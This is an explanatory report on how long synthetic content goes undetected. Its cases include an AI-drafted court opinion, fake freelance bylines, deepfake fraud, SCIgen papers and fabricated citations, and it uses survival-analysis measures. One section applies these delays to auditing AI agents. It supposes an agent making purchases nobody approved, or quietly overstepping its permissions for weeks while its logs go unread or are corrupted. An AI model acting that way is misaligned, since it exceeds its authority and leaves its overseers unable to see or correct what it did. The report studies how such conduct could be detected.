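# How long synthetic content goes undetected, and what that implies for overseeing AI agents

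## What counts as undetected, and when the clock starts and stops

Synthetic content is text, images, audio, video or account activity that software produces wholly or mostly and that someone presents as human or authentic. It includes essays under the names of invented journalists, scientific papers that cite nonexistent work, product reviews that no customer wrote, and social media accounts that no person runs. Readers and platforms catch some of it within minutes. Some goes undetected for months or years, and some is presumably never detected.

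The length of that delay is also relevant to the newer problem of how long an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions through tools over many steps) could do something unauthorised before the people responsible for it noticed. But "undetected for four months" means little unless the reader knows which dates mark the start and end of the delay.

### Six dates in one court case

On 30 June 2025 the federal district court in New Jersey put an opinion on the public docket of a securities lawsuit against CorMedix, a pharmaceutical company. The opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that, according to their lawyers, nobody had alleged they made, including that the company had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". It also attributed quotations to decisions that did not contain them, and for some of the cases it relied on, it gave the opposite of the actual outcome. The chronology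 comes mostly from a letter in which the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee questioned the judge (Grassley, 2025) and the judge's reply (Neals, 2025).

| Date | In the CorMedix case | Days after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Unknown, some time before 30 June | – |
| Publication | 30 June: the opinion goes on the docket | 0 |
| First suspicion | Unknown, but no later than 22 July, when defence lawyers write to the court | 22 at most |
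| Confirmation | 23 July for the errors; 20 October for the use of ChatGPT | 23; 112 |
| Public disclosure | 22 July for the errors, in the lawyers' filed letter; 23 October for the judge's account of ChatGPT | 22; 115 |
| Correction | 23 July: the court removes the opinion; 19 August: it issues a new one | 23; 50 |

The court withdrew the false ruling after 23 days, but nearly four months passed before the public had an official explanation. A headline with only the four-month figure would be accurate, but readers would probably think the ruling had stood for that long.

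Detection latency is the time from an item's first appearance to when someone with reason to act recognises it for what it is. Here it is at most 22 days, because the defendants' lawyers must have noticed the quotations before writing about them. The lawyers stopped the clock, as a passing reader who found a quotation odd would not have, because the false statements hurt their clients and they could take the matter to the judge.

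The words "for what it is" are harder to apply. In July the lawyers recognised the quotations as false, which is not the same as recognising them as machine-made. Press reports that Grassley cites, the latest from 4 August, quoted an unnamed person who said a temporary assistant had used an AI platform. Neals confirmed on 20 October that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, without permission. A study of false statements would count this case as detected after 22 days. A study of machine-made ones would count it as detected after 35 days or fewer if the unnamed source is accepted, and after 112 if the judge's confirmation is required. How much the AI did is still a little unclear. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* describes AI as having drafted the order, while the judge admits in his letter only to its use for research.

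The starting date also determines what is being measured. Neals wrote that drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, including cite-checking software, and that this one was docketed by mistake without that review. Counting from the intern's research would measure how well the court checks its own drafts, while counting from publication measures how quickly outsiders find what the court missed. Neals's letter gives no date for the draft, so only the second measurement is possible.

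Correction lag is the time from recognition to removal, retraction, labelling or repair. Counting from 22 July, removal took one day and the replacement opinion took 28 days. It is debatable whether the court ever labelled the error. Grassley complained that the new opinion did not mention the old one, and Neals pointed to a footnote in the new opinion. In the footnote, as he quotes it, the court says it had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion" and withdrawn it, but does not mention invented quotations.

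Other institutions are much slower. In May 2026 the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial by its own editors in which at least nine of the 31 references named articles that do not exist, or gave the wrong journal or author. Such references are a common sign of AI writing, though not proof of it. The publisher opened an investigation, the fake references became public while it was still going on, and the editorial was retracted on 12 November, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. For most of that half-year the problem had been detected but not corrected, and a count based on retraction dates would treat the whole period as time before detection.

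Reporting lag is the time between recognition and the moment someone notifies an authority, the affected party or the public. Laws that set reporting deadlines each define the start in their own way. In the CorMedix case, this lag is the hardest of the three to measure because Neals does not say when he learned what the intern had done. If the unnamed source was right, somebody knew by 4 August, and the judge's letter to the courts' administrative office followed at least 77 days later. The letter became public on 23 October, three days after that (Reuters, 2025).

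### Why nobody raised the alarm

Even with the dates settled, the same number of days can come about in very different ways, and news reports tend to merge them.

Synthetic content often goes undetected because nobody checks it. In April 2025 Business Insider ran two personal essays under the name Margaux Blanchard. *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles* (Tobitt, 2025) reports that they stayed up until 19 August, when the trade publication Press Gazette asked about the author, and were gone two and a half hours later. Those four months mostly measure how long it took for someone to ask, rather than how hard the essays were to doubt. The question arose only because Blanchard had pitched another editor, Jacob Furedi of Dispatch, a feature about a Colorado mining town called Gravemont, which gave him much more to check than an essay about parenthood would. Furedi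 could find no trace of the town, and when he asked to see the public records Blanchard said she had requested, he got no answer on that point.

In other cases someone suspects that content is synthetic but does nothing further. Furedi told Tobitt that Dispatch receives many pitches clearly written by ChatGPT and that he doesn't reply to them. That is sensible for a busy editor, but it doesn't alert the next editor who receives the same pitch, so the clock stops only for Furedi.

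A platform's software may also delete a post or suspend an account with no public explanation, so an outsider cannot tell a detected fake from something its author took down. Editors may explain little as well. Wired removed a Blanchard article two weeks after publishing it in May, saying only that it fell short of editorial standards. The Business Insider essays under the same name then stayed online for at least two more months. After admitting to the two Blanchard essays, Business Insider quietly deleted at least 34 more articles under 13 other bylines, according to The Daily Beast's *Top News Site Deletes Dozens of Articles After AI Scam Probe*. The deletions show that the editors had lost confidence in those articles, but do not establish that software wrote them.

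Finally, the makers may reveal the fake themselves, as artists, researchers and pranksters sometimes do. They then decide how long the hoax lasts. If they confess after 60 days, the audience had failed to catch the fake in that time, but nobody can know whether or when it would have done so without the confession.

### Five articles and a long tail

Medical statisticians have dealt with the same kind of problem for decades when measuring how long patients live after a diagnosis, because some patients are still alive when the study closes. In *Survival Analysis Part I*, a tutorial for cancer researchers, Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) ask authors to state what the event is and when observation starts and finishes. Defining these is also the difficulty in the CorMedix case. For fake content, the event is detection, and an item "survives" until someone recognises it as fake.

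Suppose five fake articles go online on the same day and a researcher follows them for 1,000 days.

| Day | What happens | Share still undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All five go online | 100% |
| 1 | A reader recognises article A | 80% |
| 2 | A reader recognises article B | 60% |
| 10 | An editor recognises article C | 40% |
| 700 | A researcher recognises article D | 20% |
| 1,000 | Observation ends, with article E still undetected | 20% |

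The right-hand column gives the share of items still undetected at each age. Plotted against time, these shares form the survival curve, which drops steeply in the first days and then stays almost flat for two years.

Detection hazard is the chance that an item undetected so far is detected in the next unit of time, here a day. Over the first two days, readers found two articles in nine article-days of exposure (five articles on the first day, four on the second), or about 22% a day. Between day 11 and day 700, only D and E were left, and readers found one in 1,380 article-days, or less than 0.1% a day. When the hazard falls, an article that has gone undetected for a month is likely to stay undetected much longer. The hazard could fall because readers detect the easy fakes first or because people stop reading old articles, and we can't tell which from the curve alone.

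Article E is a censored case, meaning an item known to exist that was still undetected when observation ended. Its latency is known only to exceed 1,000 days. Excluding E because it has no detection date would be a mistake, and so would recording it as detected on day 1,000.

E also shows why the mean and the median differ. The median latency is 10 days, the time by which readers and editors had found three of the five, and it stays at 10 however long E goes undetected. The mean cannot be calculated until someone finds E. With 1,000 days as E's minimum, the mean is at least 343 days, and if E lasts ten years it will be about 873. Leaving E out lowers the mean to 178 days and the median to 6. Clark and colleagues give this kind of skew as the reason survival studies seldom report means. For fake content, the median describes the typical item. Someone worried about the damage done by the few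 items that last for years needs the far end of the curve, which neither figure describes well.

Real data can be more lopsided than the toy example. *False Information on Web and Social Media* (Kumar and Shah, 2018) reports that Wikipedia editors flagged 90% of hoax articles within an hour of approving them for publication, while about 1% survived for more than a year. The clock in that study starts at approval and stops at a flag, so the distribution excludes hoaxes that nobody has ever flagged.

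The same calculation can include silent removals and confessions as censored cases, because in both the item leaves observation before any outsider detects it. But Clark and colleagues explain that the standard methods work only if the items that drop out were as likely to be detected later as those that stayed, which is doubtful here. If a platform's filter removes mainly crude fakes, which readers would soon have spotted anyway, the survival curve for the remainder will make fakes in general look harder to find than they are. Confessions may make fakes look easier to find than they are, if the people who confess are mostly those whose hoax was going well.

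### Counting what nobody has found

The base rate of delayed discovery is the share of all cases in a defined population that remain undetected after a stated time. In the toy example, it is 40% at 30 days. The denominator has to include the articles nobody has found yet. A researcher who collected only the articles exposed by day 30 would have three cases, all found within ten days, and would conclude that delayed discovery never happens. Statisticians call this distortion right truncation.

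Published percentages often lack such a denominator. Sokolov, in *Computer-generated content as a structural cause of journal retractions, 2020–2026*, found that 23.6% of all retractions in 2025 carried a tag for computer-generated or computer-aided content. This is a share of papers already caught, so it would rise if journals got better at catching such papers, even if authors submitted no more of them. An audit led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University also covered papers nobody had questioned. His group searched nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for references to work that does not exist, and found them in about one in 277 of the papers published in the first seven weeks of 2026, as Retraction Watch reported. The audit still misses any machine-written paper whose references are real, so it doesn't measure how common synthetic papers are overall.

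### From fake articles to agent logs

An AI agent tries to carry out a task, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. In an example from Scientific American, an agent asked to design a website for a new bakery might open its own account with a web host, look up examples of good marketing copy and generate the pictures. Developers usually have the agent's software keep a log, a time-stamped record of the instructions it received, the tools it used, the commands or messages it sent and the results that came back. If the bakery's agent also bought advertising that nobody had approved, the log should show the purchase and when it happened. Post-hoc audit means reading the log after the agent has acted.

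This should make the dates easier to establish than they were for the court opinion, but records have gaps. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) warn that a system's logs may not capture enough, and that someone may destroy or corrupt them. The paper draws on more than 750 incidents, which the database's editors know mainly from press reports, legal allegations and other public disclosures. Some incidents also have no clear beginning. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm, and it is uncertain when the faulty components came into use. An agent that oversteps its permissions in small ways over several weeks would pose the same difficulty.

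Delays in finding fake content seem most useful for estimating how long bad agent actions will go unnoticed when the delays came from inattention, since a log nobody opens is in much the same position as the Blanchard essays before Press Gazette asked about them. They seem less useful when the delays came from the difficulty of telling machine writing from human writing, because an auditor already knows that a machine took the action and has to work out whether anyone had authorised it. Access also differs, since any reader could have challenged the published essays, whereas an agent's log may be open to only a handful of people at the company that runs it.

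## Case reports of synthetic images, video, music and writing

Much of what the public knows about how long synthetic content goes undetected comes from scandals over a single fake. For the eight cases below, news reports and official statements give at least a rough date for both the first appearance and the discovery. The table lists them from shortest delay to longest. The byline Margaux Blanchard has two rows because Wired and Business Insider took very different amounts of time to catch it.

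| Case | First appearance | Discovery | Delay | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of an explosion at the Pentagon | 22 May 2023, about 8:42 a.m. | Same day, just before 10:30 a.m. | Under 2 hours | Local fire department, Twitter users |
| Newspaper summer reading list | 15 May 2025 in Philadelphia, 18 May in Chicago | 19 May 2025 | 4 days; 1 day | A book blogger |
| Prize-winning short story (AI use suspected) | 13 May 2026 | 18 May 2026, public accusation only | 5 days to suspicion | Readers |
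| Video call with Arup's "finance chief" | Mid-January 2024 | Late January 2024 | About a week | The employee who had paid |
| Blanchard in Wired | 7 May 2025 | May 2025 | 2 weeks at most | An editor at Wired |
| The Velvet Sundown, a band | 5 June 2025 | 25 June 2025 | 20 days | A Reddit user |
| Blanchard in Business Insider | April 2025 | August 2025 | About 4 months | An editor elsewhere, then Press Gazette |
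| Loan applications with swapped faces | September 2022 | August 2023 at the latest | 11 months at most | Hong Kong police |
| 34 other Business Insider essays (AI use suspected) | April 2024 to August 2025 | By 2 September 2025 | Up to 17 months | Business Insider's editors |

### Fakes that lasted less than a fortnight

A fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon showed smoke beside a white building. A verified Twitter account that called itself a news organisation posted it at about 8:42 a.m. (Saliba, *How verified accounts helped make fake images of a Pentagon explosion*, 2023). Just before 10:30, almost two hours later, the fire department in Arlington, Virginia, where the Pentagon stands, said there had been no explosion. PolitiFact says local authorities debunked the report within 20 minutes, but it must be counting from a later tweet that spread more widely.

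The Dow Jones index fell about 80 points between 10:06 and 10:10 and had recovered by 10:13, according to *Verified Twitter accounts share fake image of explosion near Pentagon, causing confusion* (2023), a CNN report published by NBC Palm Springs. Prices recovered before the fire department tweeted, so at least some traders seem not to have waited for an official denial. They could have doubted the picture because the building did not look much like the Pentagon. Nick Waters, an investigator quoted in The Independent's *Fake AI image of Pentagon exploding goes viral on Twitter*, pointed out that a fence melted into the crowd barriers and that nobody else had posted pictures from the scene.

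The reading list took longer to catch, although its errors were just as easy to confirm. Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, had used AI in February 2025 to put together a summer guide for King Features, which sells ready-made content to newspapers. The Philadelphia Inquirer printed the guide on 15 May without its newsroom's involvement, according to its article *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025). The Chicago Sun-Times, with a paid Sunday circulation of 51,000, followed on 18 May. Buscaglia said in Fortune (2025) that more than half of the recommended books did not exist.

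Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way* gives a timeline of what happened next. A book blogger known as Tina TBR posted the list on Instagram on the evening of 19 May, but the Sun-Times missed it. One of her followers copied it to Bluesky at 6:04 the next morning, an executive emailed the head of the paper's parent company at 8:44, and the paper posted its first public response at 9:19. King Features dismissed Buscaglia, who admitted using AI and failing to check the results. According to Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List*, the Inquirer deleted the guide from its publishing system and the Sun-Times did not charge subscribers for that edition. Sun-Times staff reported further errors in the guide nine days after the scandal broke.

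A search for any of the invented titles would have exposed the list at any time since February. The Sun-Times's circulation department had bought the guide assuming that King Features checked its own material.

A simple check also exposed the fraud at Arup, a British engineering firm. The South China Morning Post reports that in mid-January 2024 an employee in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. He was suspicious until he joined a video call with what appeared to be the finance chief and other colleagues. Over the following days he made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (US$25.6 million). Prakash (2024) reports in *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm* that the employee discovered the fraud about a week after the first message, when he asked head office.

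In the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator, the security secretary said police believed the fraudsters had played a recording made from public video clips during the call. There was no real conversation, and the later payment instructions came by text message. The employee reported the fraud on 29 January, and police told the public on 4 February, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024). Arup did not identify itself as the victim until 17 May, 109 days after the police report. The deception lasted about a week, but counting from the first message to Arup's public statement would give four months.

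Wired began to suspect Blanchard when it tried to pay her. According to the magazine's statement, reproduced in *How Wired got duped by an AI freelancer* (Roush, 2025), it published her article about online weddings on 7 May 2025. Over the next several days, she could not supply the details its payment system required and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. A suspicious editor ran the text through two AI detectors, and both classified it as likely to be human-written. Wired concluded that AI had fabricated the story only after examining its details more closely and exchanging more emails with the writer. By then, Mashable and Fast Company had already run follow-ups.

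### Fakes that lasted for weeks or months

The Velvet Sundown released its first album on 5 June 2025 and a second on 20 June. According to a blog post by the headset maker VIVE, a Reddit user called the band "100% AI-generated" on 25 June, when it had more than 300,000 monthly listeners on Spotify. The musicians had left no trace outside the band's own pages, and their photographs looked machine-made. TechRadar's *Spotify's latest breakout band The Velvet Sundown appears to be AI-generated* reported on 30 June that Deezer, a rival streaming service that scans every album with detection software, said it had labelled the albums as AI-generated. Spotify and Apple Music had not labelled them.

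On 2 July a man calling himself Andrew Frelon told Rolling Stone that he spoke for the band and that it had used Suno, an AI music generator. He admitted the next day that he had no connection with the band. Its official accounts confirmed on 5 July that the music was synthetic, as The Fader's *The Velvet Sundown’s AI saga is 2025’s weirdest music story* (2025) recounts. The delay was therefore 20 days to the Reddit post and 30 to the band's own admission. By then the band had about a million monthly listeners, though The Fader notes that fake streams could account for some of them.

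Blanchard's essays stayed up at Business Insider for four months, until Press Gazette asked about her. At least six outlets, including Business Insider, published her work. Two confirmed to Tobitt that they had paid, one of them £75. Blanchard did not answer when Press Gazette asked whether AI had written the articles.

Several other editors had turned Blanchard down. One magazine editor rejected a vague pitch and invented an example to show what was missing, Tobitt reports in *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’*. Blanchard replied that she would speak to the person in the invented example. But each published article made her next pitch look more credible.

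Business Insider's editors then searched their own archive. This was a small retrospective audit, a systematic search of past material using a method that nobody had applied when the material was published. By 2 September they had taken down at least 34 more essays, the oldest from April 2024. The Daily Beast found that one author mentioned two daughters and a son in one essay and only "sons" in another four months later. It also found that his family photograph came from a British newspaper, which a reverse image search would have shown at any time since publication. At the site's usual rate of $200 to $300 an essay, the 34 essays would have cost about $7,000 to $10,000.

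It is unclear whether AI had much to do with the essays. The Daily Beast's detection software did not classify them as written word for word by a machine, and the editor's memo, which Roush (2025) published in *Business Insider EIC*, gave only "concerns about the authors' identity or veracity" as the reason for removing them. The 17 months may measure how long invented authors can go undetected at a website, whether or not AI is involved.

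The loan fraud in Hong Kong lasted about ten months, from September 2022 to July 2023. A gang used stolen identities and face-swapping software to apply for loans online. Police uncovered the fraud through their own intelligence work and arrested nine people in August 2023. The loans came to HK$200,000, a thousandth of what Arup lost in about a week. Smaller frauds may go undetected for longer because people have less reason to look for them, but two cases aren't enough to show that.

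### An accusation that nobody has settled

In the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize, readers and then a panel of five judges cut 7,806 entries to five regional winners, according to The Free Press. The literary magazine Granta published the Caribbean winner, "The Serpent in the Grove", by a writer from Trinidad and Tobago. Each regional winner receives £2,500, according to Newswav's *AI scandal engulfs prestigious short story prize*.

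News of the winners was under embargo until 13 May. By 18 May, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, had written on Bluesky that the story looked entirely AI-generated. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) reproduces his post. WIRED's *Literary Prizewinners Are Facing AI Allegations. It Feels Like the New Normal* reports that suspicion spread to three of the five regional winners, mostly through readers, many of them writers.

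None of this reporting proves the allegations that AI wrote the stories. *Doubts Raised Over Winner of Short Story Prize* quotes Granta's publisher, Sigrid Rausing, as saying "we don't yet know, and perhaps we never will know". If the story belongs on a survival curve at all, it would have to be treated as a censored case, because counting the accusation as a detection after five days would assume that AI wrote it.

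### Do false claims about the world fail sooner?

These cases suggest the hypothesis that fakes are exposed sooner when they make claims about the world that people can check than when only their authorship is false. The fake explosion lasted less than two hours and the invented books lasted one day in Chicago, while the band lasted almost three weeks. Fiction and music contain few factual claims to refute, so doubts about their authorship can continue indefinitely.

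Comparisons between cases are weak evidence, because far more people rushed to check a reported attack on the Pentagon than a folk-rock album. Comparing how long two questions about the same item took to answer is slightly better, since the audience is the same. The fire department settled within two hours that there had been no explosion, but nobody has established who made the picture. AFP traced it no further back than an account promoting the QAnon conspiracy theory, according to its report carried by The New Arab. The evidence that AI made the picture is the judgement of experts such as Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, who saw typical structural mistakes in the building and the fence. In the CorMedix lawsuit, too, the use of ChatGPT was confirmed about three months after the lawyers had spotted the false quotations.

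This order could partly be an artefact, though. People often ask who made something only after they find that it is false, so they may never ask who made a fake that has no detectable falsehood.

Blanchard's articles also count against the simple version of the hypothesis. They were full of checkable claims, including the name of a Chicago wedding officiant who does not seem to exist, yet several of the articles stayed online for months. The Arup fraud depended on a false claim about who was speaking, and one enquiry to head office ended it. The kind of claim may matter less than whether it is easy to check and someone has a reason to check it. The fire department had a duty to find out whether there was a fire, but a reader of an essay on parenthood has little reason to investigate the author's children.

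Content openly labeled as AI-generated can still contain false claims. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) describes a false report of a bridge collapse in Chongqing that carried an explicit AI label. Anyone who read the label knew how the picture had been made, but the false emergency claim was still harmful.

### How long X takes to attach a note

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, provides much larger samples. Users write notes on posts they consider misleading, and other users rate the notes. A note appears under the post only if enough raters with differing political views find it helpful.

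In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) collected about 152,000 pairs of notes and posts involving images or video, with the notes written between January 2021 and January 2026. They used keywords and an AI model to sort the pairs into AI-generated, edited and miscaptioned material (genuine pictures with a misleading description). This sorting labelled about 11,000 image pairs and 11,000 video pairs as AI-generated. In a manual check of 600 pairs, the "AI-generated" label was right 91% of the time for images and 87% for video.

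| Material | Median hours to first note | Posts with a settled verdict on at least one note |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated images | 11.7 | 30.5% |
| Edited images | 8.5 | 30.4% |
| Miscaptioned images | 9.4 | 28.4% |
| AI-generated video | 11.3 | 36.2% |
| Edited video | 9.8 | 29.9% |
| Miscaptioned video | 9.1 | 29.5% |

AI-generated posts took about two hours longer than miscaptioned ones to receive a first note. This supports the hypothesis only weakly, because an AI picture on X usually comes with a false claim about the world as well. Chrysidis and colleagues also found that people tended to like AI-generated posts without replying or sharing, which may leave fewer objections for a note-writer to see. Once a note existed, raters reached a verdict more often for AI video than for other kinds of video, but the difference for images was very small.

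These are the times until a picture received a note, which is not always when someone recognised it as synthetic. About 40% of the notes on AI-generated images never mention AI, and some of their writers may have corrected the claim without noticing, or caring, how the picture was made.

The first note is also invisible to ordinary users until it passes the vote. For health posts of all kinds, *Better with Experience* (2026) reports a median of 6.1 to 7.1 hours before the first note, depending on the type of media, and another 6.4 to 7.3 hours before a verdict. Those medians cover only the 6,336 notes that received a verdict, not those still waiting. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites earlier research in which notes typically appeared after about 80% of a post's likes, shares and replies had happened. It also cites a study in which 91% of posts with a proposed note never showed one.

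People in the replies often dispute a misleading post long before its first Community Note. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,841 misleading posts, again not only AI-generated ones. The median time to the first comment that disputed the post with a reason or evidence was 0.1 hours (about six minutes), compared with 9.7 hours to the first note.

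I would be wary of the six minutes. -->

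## Audits of the scientific literature

Scientific papers stay in searchable archives for decades with their publication dates, so they are much easier to audit retrospectively than most other material. These audits include papers that nobody has complained about, whereas Community Notes exist only for posts that somebody already thinks are misleading.

### Nonsense papers from SCIgen

The longest record concerns SCIgen, a program that three PhD students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote in 2005 to show that some conferences would accept meaningless papers. SCIgen is much cruder than a chatbot. It randomly fills the blanks in a set of sentence templates, called a grammar, with computing terms. One of its papers, published in 2013, set out to disprove "that spreadsheets can be made knowledge-based, empathic, and compact".

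In February 2014 the publishers Springer and IEEE said they were removing more than 120 papers generated by SCIgen, according to Scientific American's *Publishers Withdraw More than 120 Gibberish Science and Engineering Papers*, a reprint of a Nature report. Cyril Labbé, a computer scientist in Grenoble, had spent two years cataloguing them in the proceedings of more than 30 conferences. The papers dated from 2008 to 2013, so the oldest had been available for at least five years.

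Most of that time seems to have passed before detection. Labbé told IEEE about one batch in December 2013, and IEEE removed it about two months later, leaving web pages that did not explain the removal. He had already reported 85 other papers in 2012. IEEE said it had then improved its checks, but it also published the spreadsheet paper, which came from a conference held the following year.

Labbé could not download everything the publishers sold, so he could not be sure he had found every SCIgen paper. Seven years later, *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature* (Cabanac and Labbé, 2021) reported 243 SCIgen papers from 19 publishers, using a more systematic search.

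*The 'Problematic Paper Screener' automatically selects suspect publications for post-publication (re)assessment* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2022) describes a detector that relies on SCIgen's unchanging templates, which include phrases such as "though many skeptics said it couldn't be done". The software searches Dimensions, an academic search engine, for these phrases and lists the papers that contain them. People then read and assess the listed papers.

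About five in six of the papers the detector flagged came from SCIgen, a precision of 83.6%. If the 243 are the papers confirmed by checking, the search must have returned about 290. Precision does not measure recall, the share of all SCIgen papers that the search found. The search would have missed any SCIgen paper whose author had reworded the telltale phrases or whose full text was not in the search engine.

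Publishers had formally retracted 12 of the 243 papers and silently removed another 34. They were still distributing the other 197 without warning readers, and were selling some of them. *Decontamination of the scientific literature* (Cabanac, 2022), a successful funding application, says that these had been in print for "many years", which is too vague to use in a survival curve. The dates are more precise for a smaller case. In February 2021, Axios' *Publisher retracts computer-generated research papers* reported that IOP Publishing had retracted five papers with clear signs of SCIgen, which it had published between 2018 and 2020. None of the five can have been in print for much more than three years before retraction.

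By then, SCIgen's output had long been easy to detect. Labbé published his first detection method in 2012 and built a website where anyone could test a paper. Springer later paid for a PhD project that produced free screening software, according to extracts from a 2021 Nature report in St. Cloud State University's *publish or perish*. IOP's five papers came out at least six years after Labbé's method. The delays therefore show how long a publisher can go without running a known test, but they are weak evidence of how long a competent forgery would go undetected.

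According to the same extracts, the publishers with the most SCIgen papers in the 2021 search were Trans Tech Publications with 57, the Indian publisher BEIESP with 54 and Atlantis Press with 39. Together they account for more than 60% of the total, and Labbé had not alerted any of them before 2014. Publishers usually moved faster once they were told. Cabanac writes that ACM, IEEE and Springer took no more than a few months to retract the nonsensical papers he and Labbé reported, but that investigations of papers that were not complete nonsense took longer.

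SCIgen papers were also very rare. Cabanac and Labbé estimated 75 per million papers in information and computing sciences.

### References to work that does not exist

SCIgen papers often had nonsensical text but genuine references, because some of the people who submitted them had edited the bibliographies to inflate citation counts. Chatbots instead tend to produce readable papers that cite nonexistent articles.

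The largest search for fabricated references is an audit by Maxim Topaz's group at Columbia University, published as a research letter in The Lancet on 7 May 2026. It covered 2,471,758 papers published between 1 January 2023 and 18 February 2026, all from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. These papers contained 125.6 million references, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026). The group checked the 97.1 million references with a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed assigns to each article it lists, and left out the other 23%.

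CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how software looked up each reference's identifier and compared the record it found with the title and other details in the citing paper. Mismatched references went through several filters meant to remove false alarms. The software then searched for the remaining references in PubMed and three other databases, including Google Scholar. The group classed a reference as fabricated if none of the four databases had the cited work, and otherwise recorded a wrong identifier.

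| Publication date of papers | Papers with at least one fabricated reference | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | About 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (last quarter only) |
| 1 January to 18 February 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

The share of affected papers rose about tenfold. The twelvefold rise in most headlines refers to the number of fabricated references, which grew faster.

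The group found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives 4,406, but two digits were almost certainly swapped, since HealthDay, CIDRAP and the university's announcement all give 4,046.

Topaz's group validated the method on 500 records and reported a precision of 91%. If that precision holds for the final count, about 360 of the 4,046 references counted as fabricated were real. Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews, told Retraction Watch that considerable detail about the methods was missing.

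Nobody has measured the audit's recall, and there are reasons to think it is low. A nonexistent article has no PubMed identifier, so a fabricated reference could enter the check only if it carried the identifier of some other article. The excluded 23% may therefore contain a higher proportion of fabricated references than the references that were checked. An anonymous commenter on the Retraction Watch article made this argument and reported finding more than 300 suspicious papers just by searching for references that listed both a J. Doe and a J. Smith as authors.

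A smaller study also suggests an undercount. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), a Nature feature, describes a random sample of more than 4,000 publications from 2025, drawn equally from five large publishers. The company Grounded AI ranked them by how suspicious their references looked, and Nature's reporters checked the top 100 by hand. They found at least one apparently nonexistent source in 65, could trace the flagged references in 22, and could not settle the other 13. Even if no publication below the top 100 cited a nonexistent source, the rate would be about one in 62, or seven times the Columbia rate for the same year. The two samples are not quite comparable, because Nature's covered all subjects and included book chapters and conference papers, but these differences would have to have a very large effect to explain a factor of seven.

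Screening also removes some problem papers before publication, so detection times measured from publication leave them out. Grounded AI's chief executive told Naddaf and Quill that its tool flags about ten times as many problem references in manuscripts submitted to publishers as in published work. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 over fake references.

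### What a fabricated reference proves

A fabricated reference does not prove that a machine wrote the paper. One publication in the *International Dental Journal* cited a garbled version of a preprint by Guillaume Cabanac, who also searches for SCIgen papers. A co-author told Naddaf and Quill that ChatGPT had suggested possible references and that a corrupted one got in by accident. Authors can also introduce fakes by asking a chatbot to format a correct reference list. Of the papers Topaz's group identified, 91% had only one or two fabricated references, and Topaz told ThePrint (*1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a fake citation*, 2026) that many were probably honest mistakes.

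Other papers look much worse. In one article on urinary surgery, 18 of 30 references were fabricated, each tailored to the topic and credited to real urologists. Two researchers coauthored 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025, and those papers contained 15 fabricated references in total. That pattern would fit a paper mill, a business that sells manuscripts or places in the author list.

Topaz's group did not rule out that growth in paper mills or changes in the archive's journal coverage caused part of the increase. Its argument that chatbots contributed is based on timing. The steep rise began in mid-2024, which the group considers about right given that papers take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication. But ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so a quick author could have published a chatbot-assisted paper by mid-2023, when the rate was still flat. The timing fits better if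 researchers took up chatbots gradually, most of them in late 2023 or later.

The most striking figure on detection latency comes from Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), which reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit. They had acted on about 45. CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* reports that none had been corrected, which is probably a looser version of the same finding.

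The 98.4% is an upper limit on the share that had gone undetected, because "no action" covers several situations. In some cases no reader had noticed the reference. In others, a reader may have noticed and told nobody, the publisher may have been investigating, or an editor may have known about a stray reference and decided to leave it. Experts disagree about the remedy. A commentary published with the audit argued for retracting every affected paper, whereas Topaz prefers a correction when one or two incidental references are fake.

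If the number of papers per month stayed roughly constant, about three quarters of the affected papers had appeared since January 2025 and were less than 14 months old when the audit ended. Journals typically take longer than that to retract a paper, so they would not yet have acted on most of these even if editors were working at the usual speed. A survival analysis would treat these papers as censored cases with short follow-up.

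A fabricated reference can be corrected quickly when its supposed author notices it, as happened with the *International Dental Journal* paper. Google Scholar alerted Cabanac that the paper had cited him. He did not recognise the reference and reported it on the review site PubPeer in January 2026, and the journal corrected it in March. Most fabricated references are not caught this way, because the supposed author either does not exist or never receives an alert.

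### Chatbot phrases left in print

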